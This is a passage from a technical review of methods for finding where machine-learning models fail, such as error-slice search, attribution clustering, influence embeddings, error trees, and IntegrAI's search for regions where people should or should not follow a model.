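*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also starts with named features, but for images. A language model that can read images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, then tags every image. The program lists every combination of tags shared by at least ten images. Adding a tag can only shrink a group, so once a combination falls below ten images, the program can skip any larger combination that includes it. A combination counts as an error slice if the model being tested is at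 least 20 points less accurate on those images than it is on average. Tagging an image doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so these slices can serve directly as regions for new cases, as long as the tagging is reliable.

On photographs of five kinds of bear, the search returned 1,086 error slices for an older network, ResNet18, and 499 for CLIP. These counts overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because an image with 20 tags belongs to 1,140 combinations of three tags, and a few difficult pictures can therefore appear in very many slices. Different models often shared their worst slices. The overlap among the worst tenth was 86% for four object detectors but only 31% for three bear classifiers. Where the overlap is high, a second model of the same kind is unlikely to do well on the slices where the first does badly.

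The method also guesses at error slices that were not found in the original images, either by replacing one tag in a known error slice with a similar tag or by asking a language model to suggest likely slices. For the bears, accuracy on the guessed slices was 7.6% lower than average with the first technique and 18.4% lower with the second.

### How the settings change the clusters

The choice of embedding matters a lot. When Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the clustering fixed and changed only the embedding, the classifier's own internal representation did nearly 15 points worse on photographs than CLIP or another general image model. The gap was much smaller when a misleading feature caused the errors. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent the sky, but it may hardly represent a rare kind of bird. The best choice also depends on the images. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, Domino,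 which uses CLIP, did better than another method, Spotlight, on photographs but worse on computer-generated shapes.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) combined two kinds of embedding for 1,253 benchmark questions, one representing each question's meaning and the other recording which of 18 language models had failed it. Changing the weight on meaning changed both the number of clusters and the share of questions that fitted into none.

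| Weight on meaning | Clusters | Questions in no cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 45.2% |

Saban preferred the weight of 0.1, which leaves out the fewest questions, although the clusters at 0.3 were better separated. A repeat run at 0.1 gave 23 clusters instead of 25. The clusters carried over to models that were not used to form them. When a new model's weaknesses were ranked using 50 questions spread over the clusters, the estimated order had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.34 using 50 random questions. The advantage over other sampling methods disappeared at 100 questions. The failure rates apply only to hard questions, because Saban kept only those that at least one leading model failed.

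The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But a clustering method could also produce more clusters simply because it has more failures to divide. Using too few clusters merges separate problems, while using too many leaves too few examples in each to estimate its error rate reliably. If the 400 night images were split into 40 clusters of ten, chance alone would spread the clusters' error rates by about 15 percentage points either side of 35%.

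A minimum size guards against this but hides small regions. HiBug2's minimum of ten is low. If ResNet18 were as accurate on a group of ten bears as it is overall, at 78%, the group would still have a 5% chance of qualifying as an error slice, and the search covers thousands of groups. Plumb and colleagues tried two minimum sizes for Spotlight. Both found nearly the same share of slices on average, but one was better for broad slices and the other for narrow ones. There may be no single setting that finds all of a model's weaknesses, and choosing one requires a list of the true slices, which nobody has outside an artificial test.

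### Finding no errors is not finding strength

Most of these methods search for weakness. Domino's mixture model also produces clusters where the model is nearly always right, but the method sets them aside, and PlaneSpot and HiBug2 rank the worst groups first. The remaining regions may not be safe to leave to the model, because the search can miss errors. Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices in its own test, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

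A good average doesn't show that the model is reliable on every kind of image in a group either. The model in the example is right on 95% of the 600 daytime images, which leaves 30 errors. All 30 could come from 40 pictures taken into a low sun. The model would then be wrong on three quarters of those and right on every other daytime image. A search with a minimum slice size of 50 could not return the 40 pictures as a separate slice.

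Calling a region strong requires choosing the accuracy that the work needs and testing whether the model exceeds it on cases that weren't used to find the region. EvalTree comes closest to this. Accuracy in its strong nodes was generally above the threshold on questions not used to build the tree, but this check also pooled results across nodes, and a strong node can contain a weak group too small for the tree to separate.

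## Explaining what the cases in a cluster have in common

A clustering program returns lists of cases. Before people can use such a list to assign work, they need an accurate description of what its cases have in common. Researchers bring in explanation at three points. Some group cases by why the model answered as it did, so that the explanation shapes the clusters. Some search for a rule that picks out many errors, such as "night and no street lighting", and the rule then describes the group. Others take a finished cluster and look for words that fit it.

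### Grouping cases by the reasons for an answer

Two photographs can look alike even though the model relied on different parts of them. An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, computed such maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the model's output score for a label, such as "horse", and passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

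Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. All the pixel scores add up to the output score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then shrank the maps to the same small size and clustered them, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It links each map to similar ones and looks for groups with few links between them. A person looks through the clusters and works out what the maps in each one have in common.

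SpRAy found four clusters among photographs of horses when applied to an older type of classifier. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a small piece of text that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these two clusters held upright pictures and the other wide ones, probably because the tag ends up in a different place when maps of different shapes shrink to the same size. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

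A search for errors would have missed this, because the tag helped the classifier get horse pictures right. The classifier would seem strong on tagged pictures, but that strength would vanish on photographs from another source. SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the images, which the researchers had overlooked when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

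*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by scoring how far each cluster stands apart from the others, so people can look at the oddest ones first. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) provides current tools for the whole process, including an interactive viewer. A person still has to interpret the clusters, and a heatmap shows only which pixels mattered, not whether their colour, texture or shape was responsible.

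The reason for an error may also lie in the training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test cases that the same training examples affected in similar ways. The influence of a training example on a test case is the estimated change in the model's loss on that case, a measure of its error, if someone removed the example and retrained the model. A formula gives the estimate without any retraining:

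influence = ∇L(training example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(test case)

L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with each model parameter. H describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameter values.

A full list of influences on one test case would be as long as the training set. The method, InfEmbed, therefore gives each training example and test case an influence embedding, which is a list of 100 numbers in most of the experiments. To approximate a training example's influence on a test case, it multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds up the results. InfEmbed then clusters the test cases with K-means, which assigns each case to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. It can also find the training examples that did the most harm for each cluster.

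Wang and colleagues tried this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a network that classified 69% of them correctly. One cluster mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training images came from various classes, but all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A method that grouped pictures by what they show would probably have put snakes and clocks in separate clusters.

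InfEmbed also did well at recovering known slices. On the test settings of Eyuboglu and colleagues, it beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause of error. On part of Plumb and colleagues' test with simple shapes, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted slices, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's.

Like Domino's clusters, these can't be used directly to assign new cases, because the gradient depends on the correct label. Using the label also separates errors from correct answers very sharply. If the calculation covers only the network's last layer, the similarity of two cases before the adjustment for H is

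(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

where y is the correct label, p the predicted probabilities and x the network's internal representation of the case. For a confident correct answer, y − p is close to zero, so such cases have little similarity to any error.

In a test on 7,600 news articles, nine clusters picked for their low accuracy held about 438 of the model's 475 errors and only about 14 correct answers. One consisted of 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. But this doesn't show that the model usually misclassifies business articles that name a country, because the ones it classified correctly would be in other clusters. Another cluster contained articles about technology companies, and the labels used to score the model on them may have been wrong.

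### Stating a region as a rule

A decision tree avoids the problem of unknown labels if its tests use only features that are visible in advance. To build an error tree, researchers record whether the model was right or wrong on each case and fit a tree that predicts this from the features.

Suppose that for each of the thousand day and night images we know the time of day and whether the road has street lighting. The model gets 170 images wrong. The fitting program compares the possible splits and chooses the one that best separates errors from correct answers, which here is the time of day. This leaves 30 errors among the 600 day images and 140 among the 400 night images. The program then splits the night images by street lighting. The model gets 104 of the 160 images of unlit roads wrong, compared with 36 of the 240 images of lit roads. The branch "night and unlit" therefore has an error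 rate of 65%. It contains 61% of the errors in 16% of the images, and anyone can check whether a new image belongs to it.

*Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) reviews tree-based methods and attributes their popularity mainly to how easy they are to read, since more sophisticated methods exist. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) learns similar rules from held-out data, partly to help users better predict when to trust a system.

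People can understand a rule only as well as they understand the features it uses. In one example from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), a single split in a decision tree produces a branch that contains 46% of the failures and has an error rate of 32%, 11 points above the base rate. The rule for this branch is that feature 1634 of a neural network is below 1.3779. To put that into words, someone has to compare images with high and low values of the feature. The system Pandora, described in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), builds its tree from clusters that people and programs have already described. Its rules are easier to read, but they depend on the clusters being meaningful.

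The robust-feature study also fitted a separate tree to each group of images. The trees isolated errors better when the images were grouped by their correct label than when they were grouped by the model's prediction. The correct label isn't known for a new case, so the better trees can help a developer but can't be used to assign new cases.

Deeper trees can isolate more errors, but they can also fit coincidences in the data. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) used trees with up to ten successive splits to predict errors in video from average colour, brightness and the share of edges in the picture. The trees were reasonably accurate on the training data but no better than chance on test data, even when it came from the same scene. The researchers suspect that the trees had learned patterns shared only by frames close together in time.

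### Drafting a description and looking for counterexamples

A region defined as a neighbourhood in an embedding space has no rule that people can read. Mozannar and colleagues' method, IntegrAI, uses a language model to describe such regions. In an earlier study by members of the same group, only half the participants described the regions accurately on their own.

The procedure needs a short text for each case, such as an image caption. It gives the language model the captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and asks for a description that separates them. It then embeds the description and searches for two counterexamples, the case outside the region that is most similar to the description and the case inside that is least similar. The procedure adds both captions to its examples, asks for a new description, and repeats these steps a set number of times.

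Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a region of photographs showing highways at night without cars. The first draft of the description mentions highways, night and several kinds of weather, but not the absence of cars, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The search then finds a city street at night with many cars, outside the region, and a highway on a clear night, inside it. The next draft contrasts clear highways with busy city streets. After one more round, the draft describes driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night in various weather conditions.

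The outside examples keep a description from being too broad. In a test on sets of photographs that each contained a particular object, the language model described the apple photographs as "fruit" when it saw only examples from the set, and as "apple" when it also saw outside examples. The average improvement across all objects was small. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct word, descriptions scored 65 without outside examples, 67 with them, and 68 after ten rounds of revision, each with a standard error of about 3 points. Two simpler methods scored 40 and 44.

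The counterexamples test whether the description matches the region's borders, not whether the model is weak, or the human strong, on all the cases the description covers. If the description also fits many cases outside the region, people who follow it will apply the advice to those cases too.

### Descriptions that fit but mislead

Many researchers have judged clusters by their coherence, or how much the cases share one describable property. They assume that a high-error cluster reveals a real weakness if people can say what its cases have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience.

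The students saw photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and saw whether an image-recognition model had detected the object in each one. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each group they saw, the students each described one kind of photograph that they thought the model did badly on, and marked the photographs that fitted the description. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each of 60 groups.

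To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by their similarity to the description, then picked by hand up to 40 that matched it. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Range across three ways of checking |
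|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20–48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41–67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53–89% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. All three ways of checking gave the same ranking, but the percentages varied widely depending on how the researchers retrieved the photographs and what they compared them with. For example, the model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP rated most typical of it, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. With samples of only 15 to 40 photographs and an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is also large, at 8 to 13 points, so some hypotheses near the 20-point limit probably fell on the wrong side of it.

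For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of photographs that fitted a description barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The three students who looked at each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and three different descriptions for 30%.

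Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for high error rates, so they can collect only the failures from a wider group, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people. This can happen even when a cluster includes a few correct answers. Suppose that the model detects 83% of the giraffes in 200 photographs of giraffes among trees, its usual rate for giraffes, and that an algorithm puts 16 of the 34 misses in a cluster with four of the successes. "Giraffes among trees" would describe every photograph in the cluster without identifying a weakness. The missed giraffes might also be far from the camera, or they might have nothing else in common.

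The same thing can happen in a search for strengths. A cluster of successes can make a model look reliable on a broad kind of case when it is only average there, and people who rely on the description would then trust the model too much.

### Measuring the whole group

The remedy is to collect all the cases that match a description, including those the model got right, and measure the model's accuracy again on all of them. Collecting the cases by hand is slow, and searching for keywords misses too many. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a search of hotel reviews for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews that discussed location. A longer search pattern, written after reading many of the reviews, found 65%.

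Their tool, SemSlicer, instead turns a description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every case. A stronger model can first label a few examples to guide a cheaper one, and a person can edit the question. For 6,000 online comments, the most accurate fully automatic version cost about $1.70 per description, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the tool finds most of a group and includes few other cases. The average F1 was 72% for the most accurate automatic version and 76% when a person helped with the instructions. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the original labels. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 did belong.

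Although its groups were imperfect, SemSlicer identified all seven on which a model was significantly less accurate than average. It also wrongly flagged comments about gay people as a weakness of a hate-speech classifier. The classifier was 71% accurate on such comments, slightly above its average, but only 64% accurate on the ones SemSlicer had collected. Mistakes about which cases belong to a group can therefore make a model look weak where it isn't.

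This problem can be avoided when assigning work if the same tool will later decide which new cases go to the person. The model's accuracy should then be measured on the cases the tool selects, even if a few of them don't fit the description. Changing the tool or the wording of the question can change the selection, so the accuracy has to be measured again.

Looking at the collected cases can also show that the description was wrong for its purpose. One researcher used SemSlicer to find texts about gender, but many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher was interested in power imbalances, and searching for those gave more useful groups.

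### Testing many descriptions

Language models can now propose large numbers of possible weaknesses, which makes it more likely that some will look real by chance. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates descriptions of cases where systems that locate objects in images might fail. Some descriptions, such as "bicycle at night", come from a language model's general knowledge, and others come from captions of the images being tested. A model that can read images then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a description. It scores objects the system handled correctly as well as those it got wrong, so that the two groups can be compared.

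GH-ESD keeps a description if objects that match it better have a higher error rate. To test this, it sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping groups, and checks whether the steepest slope is above 0.2. This test can be weak because the groups may contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many slopes can easily exceed 0.2 by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

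On the researchers' benchmark for object detection, on average, 73% of the top ten cases for each slice belonged to a known slice, compared with 63% for the best competing method. But they had first corrected every prediction outside the known slices. Real data also contain scattered errors, which could make false patterns more common.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, deal with chance more directly. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, that the researchers fix before looking at the errors. It divides the cases into two sets. On the first, it compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the cases, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance. For any minimum difference, the estimated share of false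 findings is

(number of real properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

Suppose there are 41 real properties and 100 decoys, and three properties and two decoys pass. We would expect about 0.41 × 2 = 0.82 false findings among the three, or 27%. JANUS accepts at most 10%, so it would have to raise the minimum. A property that passes must also show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the second set of cases.

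Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to Claude Haiku 4.5. In 160 questions, the model had to find a code linked to a project through a series of tables. Its error rate was 65% when this took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns in the errors, but five involved these long chains and so probably reflect a single weakness. On samples from two public benchmarks, another program found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested, and neither did standard statistical tests. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that any pattern had to be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 3% to 9% of runs, compared with under 2% for a standard correction for multiple tests.

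The benchmark samples had only 150 and 115 questions, too few to rule out real weaknesses. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the true difference was about 36 points with 150 questions, or about 46 points with 115.

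## Finding where a person and a model differ in accuracy

Giving a person the cases a model handles poorly helps only if the person does better on them, and some cases are hard for both. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 19.3% of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. This was the model's lowest score on any of their datasets, but the majority vote of their human raters was right on only 12.5%. The raters were members of the public, and specialists might well have beaten the model. The model also did better than the raters on 122 questions from several datasets where it was least confident, scoring 37.7% to their 28.4%.

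People can also be more accurate than a model on tasks that the model does well. Shi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on eight datasets. It scored highest, 76.9%, at judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, but the human vote scored 84.7% on the same plans. On a set of reasoning questions, the model scored 40.3% and people scored 39.9%. Anyone who assigned people the tasks with the highest model error rates first would give them the reasoning questions before the plans, but this would not improve accuracy on the reasoning questions.

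### The gain from changing whom to follow

Finding where people are stronger than a model requires comparing the errors of both. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) rank cases by how much the expected human error exceeds the algorithm's, and give the highest-ranked cases to the algorithm. They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye disease caused by diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors and 4% for the algorithm, and dividing the images between them lowered it to about 3.5%. Part of this gain arose because doctors no longer had to look at every image and could give more opinions on the rest.

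Mozannar and colleagues measure the gain against what people already do. Someone who works with a model follows it on some cases and ignores it on others, and a new rule helps only if it changes those decisions for the better. For a region N, the gain is

gain(N) = Σ [loss(yᵢ, decision under the old habit) − loss(yᵢ, decision under the new rule)]

where the sum runs over the cases i in the region and yᵢ is the correct answer. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the gain is the number of errors the rule removes minus the number it adds.

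Four invented regions of 100 images each show how this differs from the model's error rate.

| Region | Model's errors | Person's errors | Whom the person follows now | Better choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, thick fog | 50 | 50 | Own judgement | Either | 0 |
| Night, unlit road | 40 | 15 | The model | Own judgement | 25 |
| Night, lit street | 30 | 15 | Own judgement | Own judgement | 0 |
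| Clear day | 5 | 20 | Own judgement | The model | 15 |

Ranking conditions by the model's errors would put foggy nights first, even though no rule helps there. Clear days would come last, but a rule for them would remove 15 errors. On lit streets, the person is much more accurate than the model but already ignores the model there.

Even when the accuracies are the same, people can need opposite advice depending on how much they already rely on the model. In the earlier example of a thousand day and night images, people who always trust their own judgement would make 90 fewer errors if they followed the model on the day images. People who always follow the model would make 80 fewer if they ignored it on the night images.

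A rule can also do harm where people already choose well when to follow the model. Suppose the person and the model would each get 20 of 100 images wrong alone, but the person spots many of the model's mistakes and makes 12 errors when using it. A rule to always follow the model on these images, or to always ignore it, would bring the errors back up to 20.

### How IntegrAI searches for regions

IntegrAI, the method of Mozannar and colleagues, needs two human records for each case. One is the answer a person gives without seeing the model's. The other is whether a person who could see the model's answer relied on it. The researchers counted a person as relying on the model if they pressed a "Use AI" button.

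A case belongs to a region if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

Here z is the list of numbers that represents the case, c is the region's centre and γ is its radius. The weights w multiply each difference between z and c before the formula combines them into one distance. The list z includes the model's answer as well as the embedding, so a region can be limited to images where the model predicts a traffic light.

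The weights determine which features matter. Suppose z held two numbers between 0 and 1, brightness and amount of traffic, and the region had its centre at 0.1 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.2. With weights of 1 and 1, the region would contain only dark pictures with moderate traffic. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 would make it contain every picture with a brightness below 0.3, regardless of traffic.

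The search looks for the centre, radius and weights that give the largest gain, within limits on the region's size and consistency. Consistency is the share of cases where the region's advice is the better choice. Mozannar and colleagues count following the model as better only if the model is right and the person is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, they count ignoring it as better. This makes the consistency limit much harder to meet for regions where people should follow the model. Following the model counts as better on only 114 of the 600 daytime images (19%), even though following it by day removes 90 of the person's errors. At night, ignoring it counts as better on 361 of the 400 images (90%).

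Finding the best region is difficult because each case is either inside or outside. A small shift of the centre usually changes nothing, and then the gain jumps when a case crosses the border. Standard optimisation methods need a slope to follow, so IntegrAI gives each case a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (γ − dᵢ)))

where dᵢ is the weighted distance of case i from the centre. A case exactly on the border has a membership of 0.5. At 0.1 inside the border the membership is 0.88, at 0.1 outside it is 0.12, and at 0.3 outside it is almost zero. The search then maximises

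Σᵢ sᵢ × gᵢ − λ × (amount by which the region breaks the limits)

where gᵢ is the gain on case i and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a case 0.1 outside the border has a gain of 1, enlarging the radius by 0.1 raises its contribution from 0.12 to 0.5. The search can therefore detect that a slightly larger region would be better before the case is fully inside.

The program runs this search twice, once with the advice to follow the model and once with the advice to ignore it. Each time, it tries several typical cases as starting centres, improves each one briefly, and continues with the most promising. It keeps whichever advice gives the larger gain, and adds the region to its list if that gain reaches a set minimum. It then recalculates the gain on every case before looking for the next region, so that correcting the same error again doesn't count as a gain. Where regions overlap, people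 follow the advice that most of them give. Outside all regions, people use the model as they did before.

Suppose people follow the model on a random half of the thousand images, the habit Mozannar and colleagues assumed in their tests. They would make 175 errors on average. Adding the daytime region would remove 45 of these and adding the night region another 40, leaving 90 errors, the same number as under the day/night rule.

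The method only penalizes regions that break the limits on size and consistency, so the minimum gain is the one strict condition. In the tests, that minimum was two fewer errors in a training set of several thousand cases, which a region could easily reach by chance.

### Results on four datasets

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with Domino, K-means clustering, and an earlier search method by some of the same researchers. Each method found ten regions. For each region found by the other three methods, they chose whichever advice led to fewer errors. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions on held-out data.

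| Method | Traffic lights in blurred images | Exam questions | Sentiment of texts | Objects in blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8 | 45.3 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| Domino | 18.9 | 48.1 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| K-means | 19.0 | 45.3 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Earlier search | 18.9 | 46.1 | 20.0 | 23.8 |

These are averages over five random splits of each dataset, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.6 points. IntegrAI had a clear lead only on the traffic-light images. K-means, which groups examples only by similarity, did as well on exam questions, perhaps because questions on the same subject already lie close together in the embedding. All three alternatives were slightly better on sentiment, though by less than the uncertainty.

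Most of these tests could not show whether the method finds human strengths. On three of the datasets, the "person" was a simulation that gave correct answers at random, 80% of the time for traffic lights, 50% for exam questions and 70% for photographs. Such a person is equally accurate throughout a dataset, so the method could only find where the model is better or worse than that fixed level. For traffic lights, always following the simulated person would give an error rate of 20%, and always following the model about 22%. Only the sentiment data contained answers from real people, and IntegrAI had no advantage there.

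### Useful regions that do not match the true ones

Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether the search recovers regions they built into the data. They simulated a person and a model with four regions each, such as night or clear weather. Accuracy was 95% in half the regions, 60% in the other half, and 75% everywhere else.

They compared the regions found with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of cases. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two cases together or both keep them apart.

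adjusted Rand index = (share of pairs agreed on − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose the true groups are ABC and DEF, and a program returns AB and CDEF. The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the index is (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6), or 0.32.

With ten regions, IntegrAI scored 0.02 on traffic lights, 0.17 on exam questions and 0.07 on photographs. The best alternative scored 0.05, 0.11 and 0.04. In the conference version of the paper, Mozannar and colleagues report higher scores for IntegrAI of 0.06, 0.41 and 0.08. In that version, the true regions did not overlap, and the limits on size and consistency were different. Recovery was poor on both kinds of image in both versions, but the result for exam questions depended heavily on the set-up.

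A program can recover the groups poorly and still lead to good decisions. Suppose it divides the 600 daytime images into ten groups of 60 and the 400 night images into ten groups of 40. It advises people to follow the model in every daytime group and ignore it in every night group. The decisions are the same as under the day/night rule, with 91% accuracy, but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.09.

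Such a result is good enough if software assigns the images, but it is less useful to people who have to remember the regions or want to know why the model fails. For the real traffic-light images, the language model described one of IntegrAI's regions as city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs. That description fits almost any picture in the dataset, so a driver could not use it to decide when to trust the model.

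### The cost of human answers

Human answers are harder to collect than model answers because people have to be recruited and paid. For the traffic-light images, Mozannar and colleagues had answers and reliance decisions from 25 participants, covering only 400 images. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on this data to predict what people would answer and when they would rely on the model. The region search then ran on these predictions for the whole dataset, so it could not find a human strength that the random forests had missed. A region with 1% of the images, the minimum size in the tests, would contain only about four that a participant had judged.

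Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people to get three votes on each of their 3,957 items without help from a model and three with each of two kinds of help. Even this dataset is small for comparing regions. Exactly one party was right on 28% of the items, so the difference in accuracy over n similar cases has a standard error of about √(0.28/n). A five-point difference exceeds two standard errors only with about 450 cases or more. Comparing accuracy in ten separate regions would therefore need about 4,500 cases, more than the whole dataset.

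When a new model comes out, researchers can reuse the answers that people gave without help, as long as the task and the people stay similar. Records of how much people relied on the old model are harder to reuse, because people may trust the new one more or less.

### One person or an average of many

Mozannar and colleagues pooled the answers of all their participants, so their regions describe an average person and can miss individual strengths. Suppose one person labels 95% of rainy images and 65% of foggy ones correctly, and another does the reverse. On average they score 80% in both kinds of weather. If the model also scores 80% in both, the pooled data contain no region where a rule would help. But each person would gain 15 percentage points by following the model in the weather they label less accurately.

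Finding one person's strengths requires many answers from that person. Participants in the traffic-light study judged 20 images at a time, or only two for each of ten regions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest estimating a person's abilities from their characteristics and a few answers, but leave this to future work.

Voting also complicates the comparison, because a group's vote is usually more accurate than one member's answer. In Xu and colleagues' data, individual raters averaged 43.5% accuracy and the majority vote reached 49.9%. The majority vote beat the model on only one dataset, a set of deception tasks called Hidden Agenda. The vote scored 83.3% there and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. Individual raters averaged 77.8%, so someone working alone would have done better to follow the model.

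The number of voters can even reverse a comparison. Shi and colleagues found that their data mistakenly included some older answers, so one set of factual questions averaged 7.26 unaided answers each, compared with about 3.15 from people who had help. The extra voters made unaided people look more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. The researchers removed the older answers. If a region's human accuracy comes from a vote of three, it supports giving cases there to three people, and one person's accuracy has to be measured separately.

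### Later tests of the approach

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether IntegrAI finds known weaknesses of language models. They grouped mathematics and exam questions by existing labels, such as the school standard a problem tests. A group counted as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. Another language model then rated how well each method's closest description matched each known weakness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

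When the methods were given only the questions, IntegrAI's average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 across seven combinations of model and dataset. A much simpler method was to give GPT-4o all the failed questions and ask what they had in common. Its average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 and were higher in five of the seven comparisons. The ratings do not penalise false descriptions, so a method can score well by listing many descriptions. The test also used no human answers, so it measures how well the methods find a model's weaknesses but not how well they find human strengths.

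Shi and colleagues trained a predictor directly on the difference between people's correctness and the model's. Its input is the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B after the model has processed a question but before it answers. After training on 794 questions, the predictor chose between person and model on eight test datasets. The resulting accuracy was higher than that of either people or the model alone on two datasets, by 0.8 and 3.8 points. It equalled people's accuracy on four others, probably because the predictor assigned people nearly every question, and was lower than the better party's on the remaining two.

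Human strengths found on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini use Xu and colleagues' patterns to choose between its own answers and people's. When the model's instructions gave no worked examples, this routing scored about one point lower on average than the model alone, and 6.9 points lower on questions about different cultures. On one set of deception tasks, it scored 4.6 points higher than the model alone but 7 points lower than people alone. Both the tasks and the model had changed since the earlier study, so it isn't clear which change made the patterns less useful.

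The differences may also become harder to find as models pull further ahead of people. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) studies teams in which programs that imitate people stand in for the human members. Choosing perfectly between the two members still brought large gains when one was much stronger. But as the gap in skill grew, both expert knowledge and statistical learning became less effective at finding each member's relative strengths.

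## Cases a model cannot tell apart but a person can

Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, but a doctor who has examined both patients correctly says that only one has a partly collapsed lung. An algorithm that sees only the X-rays must give both patients the same answer. If the doctor gets more such pairs right than luck would explain, the doctor must be using information that the X-rays don't contain. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) builds on this idea. It looks for regions where a person's answers contain information that no model in a whole class can supply, whereas IntegrAI looks for regions where people would make fewer errors by changing when they follow one particular model.

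### Swapping doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested this on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients, uses nine facts about each one, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital after being sent home.

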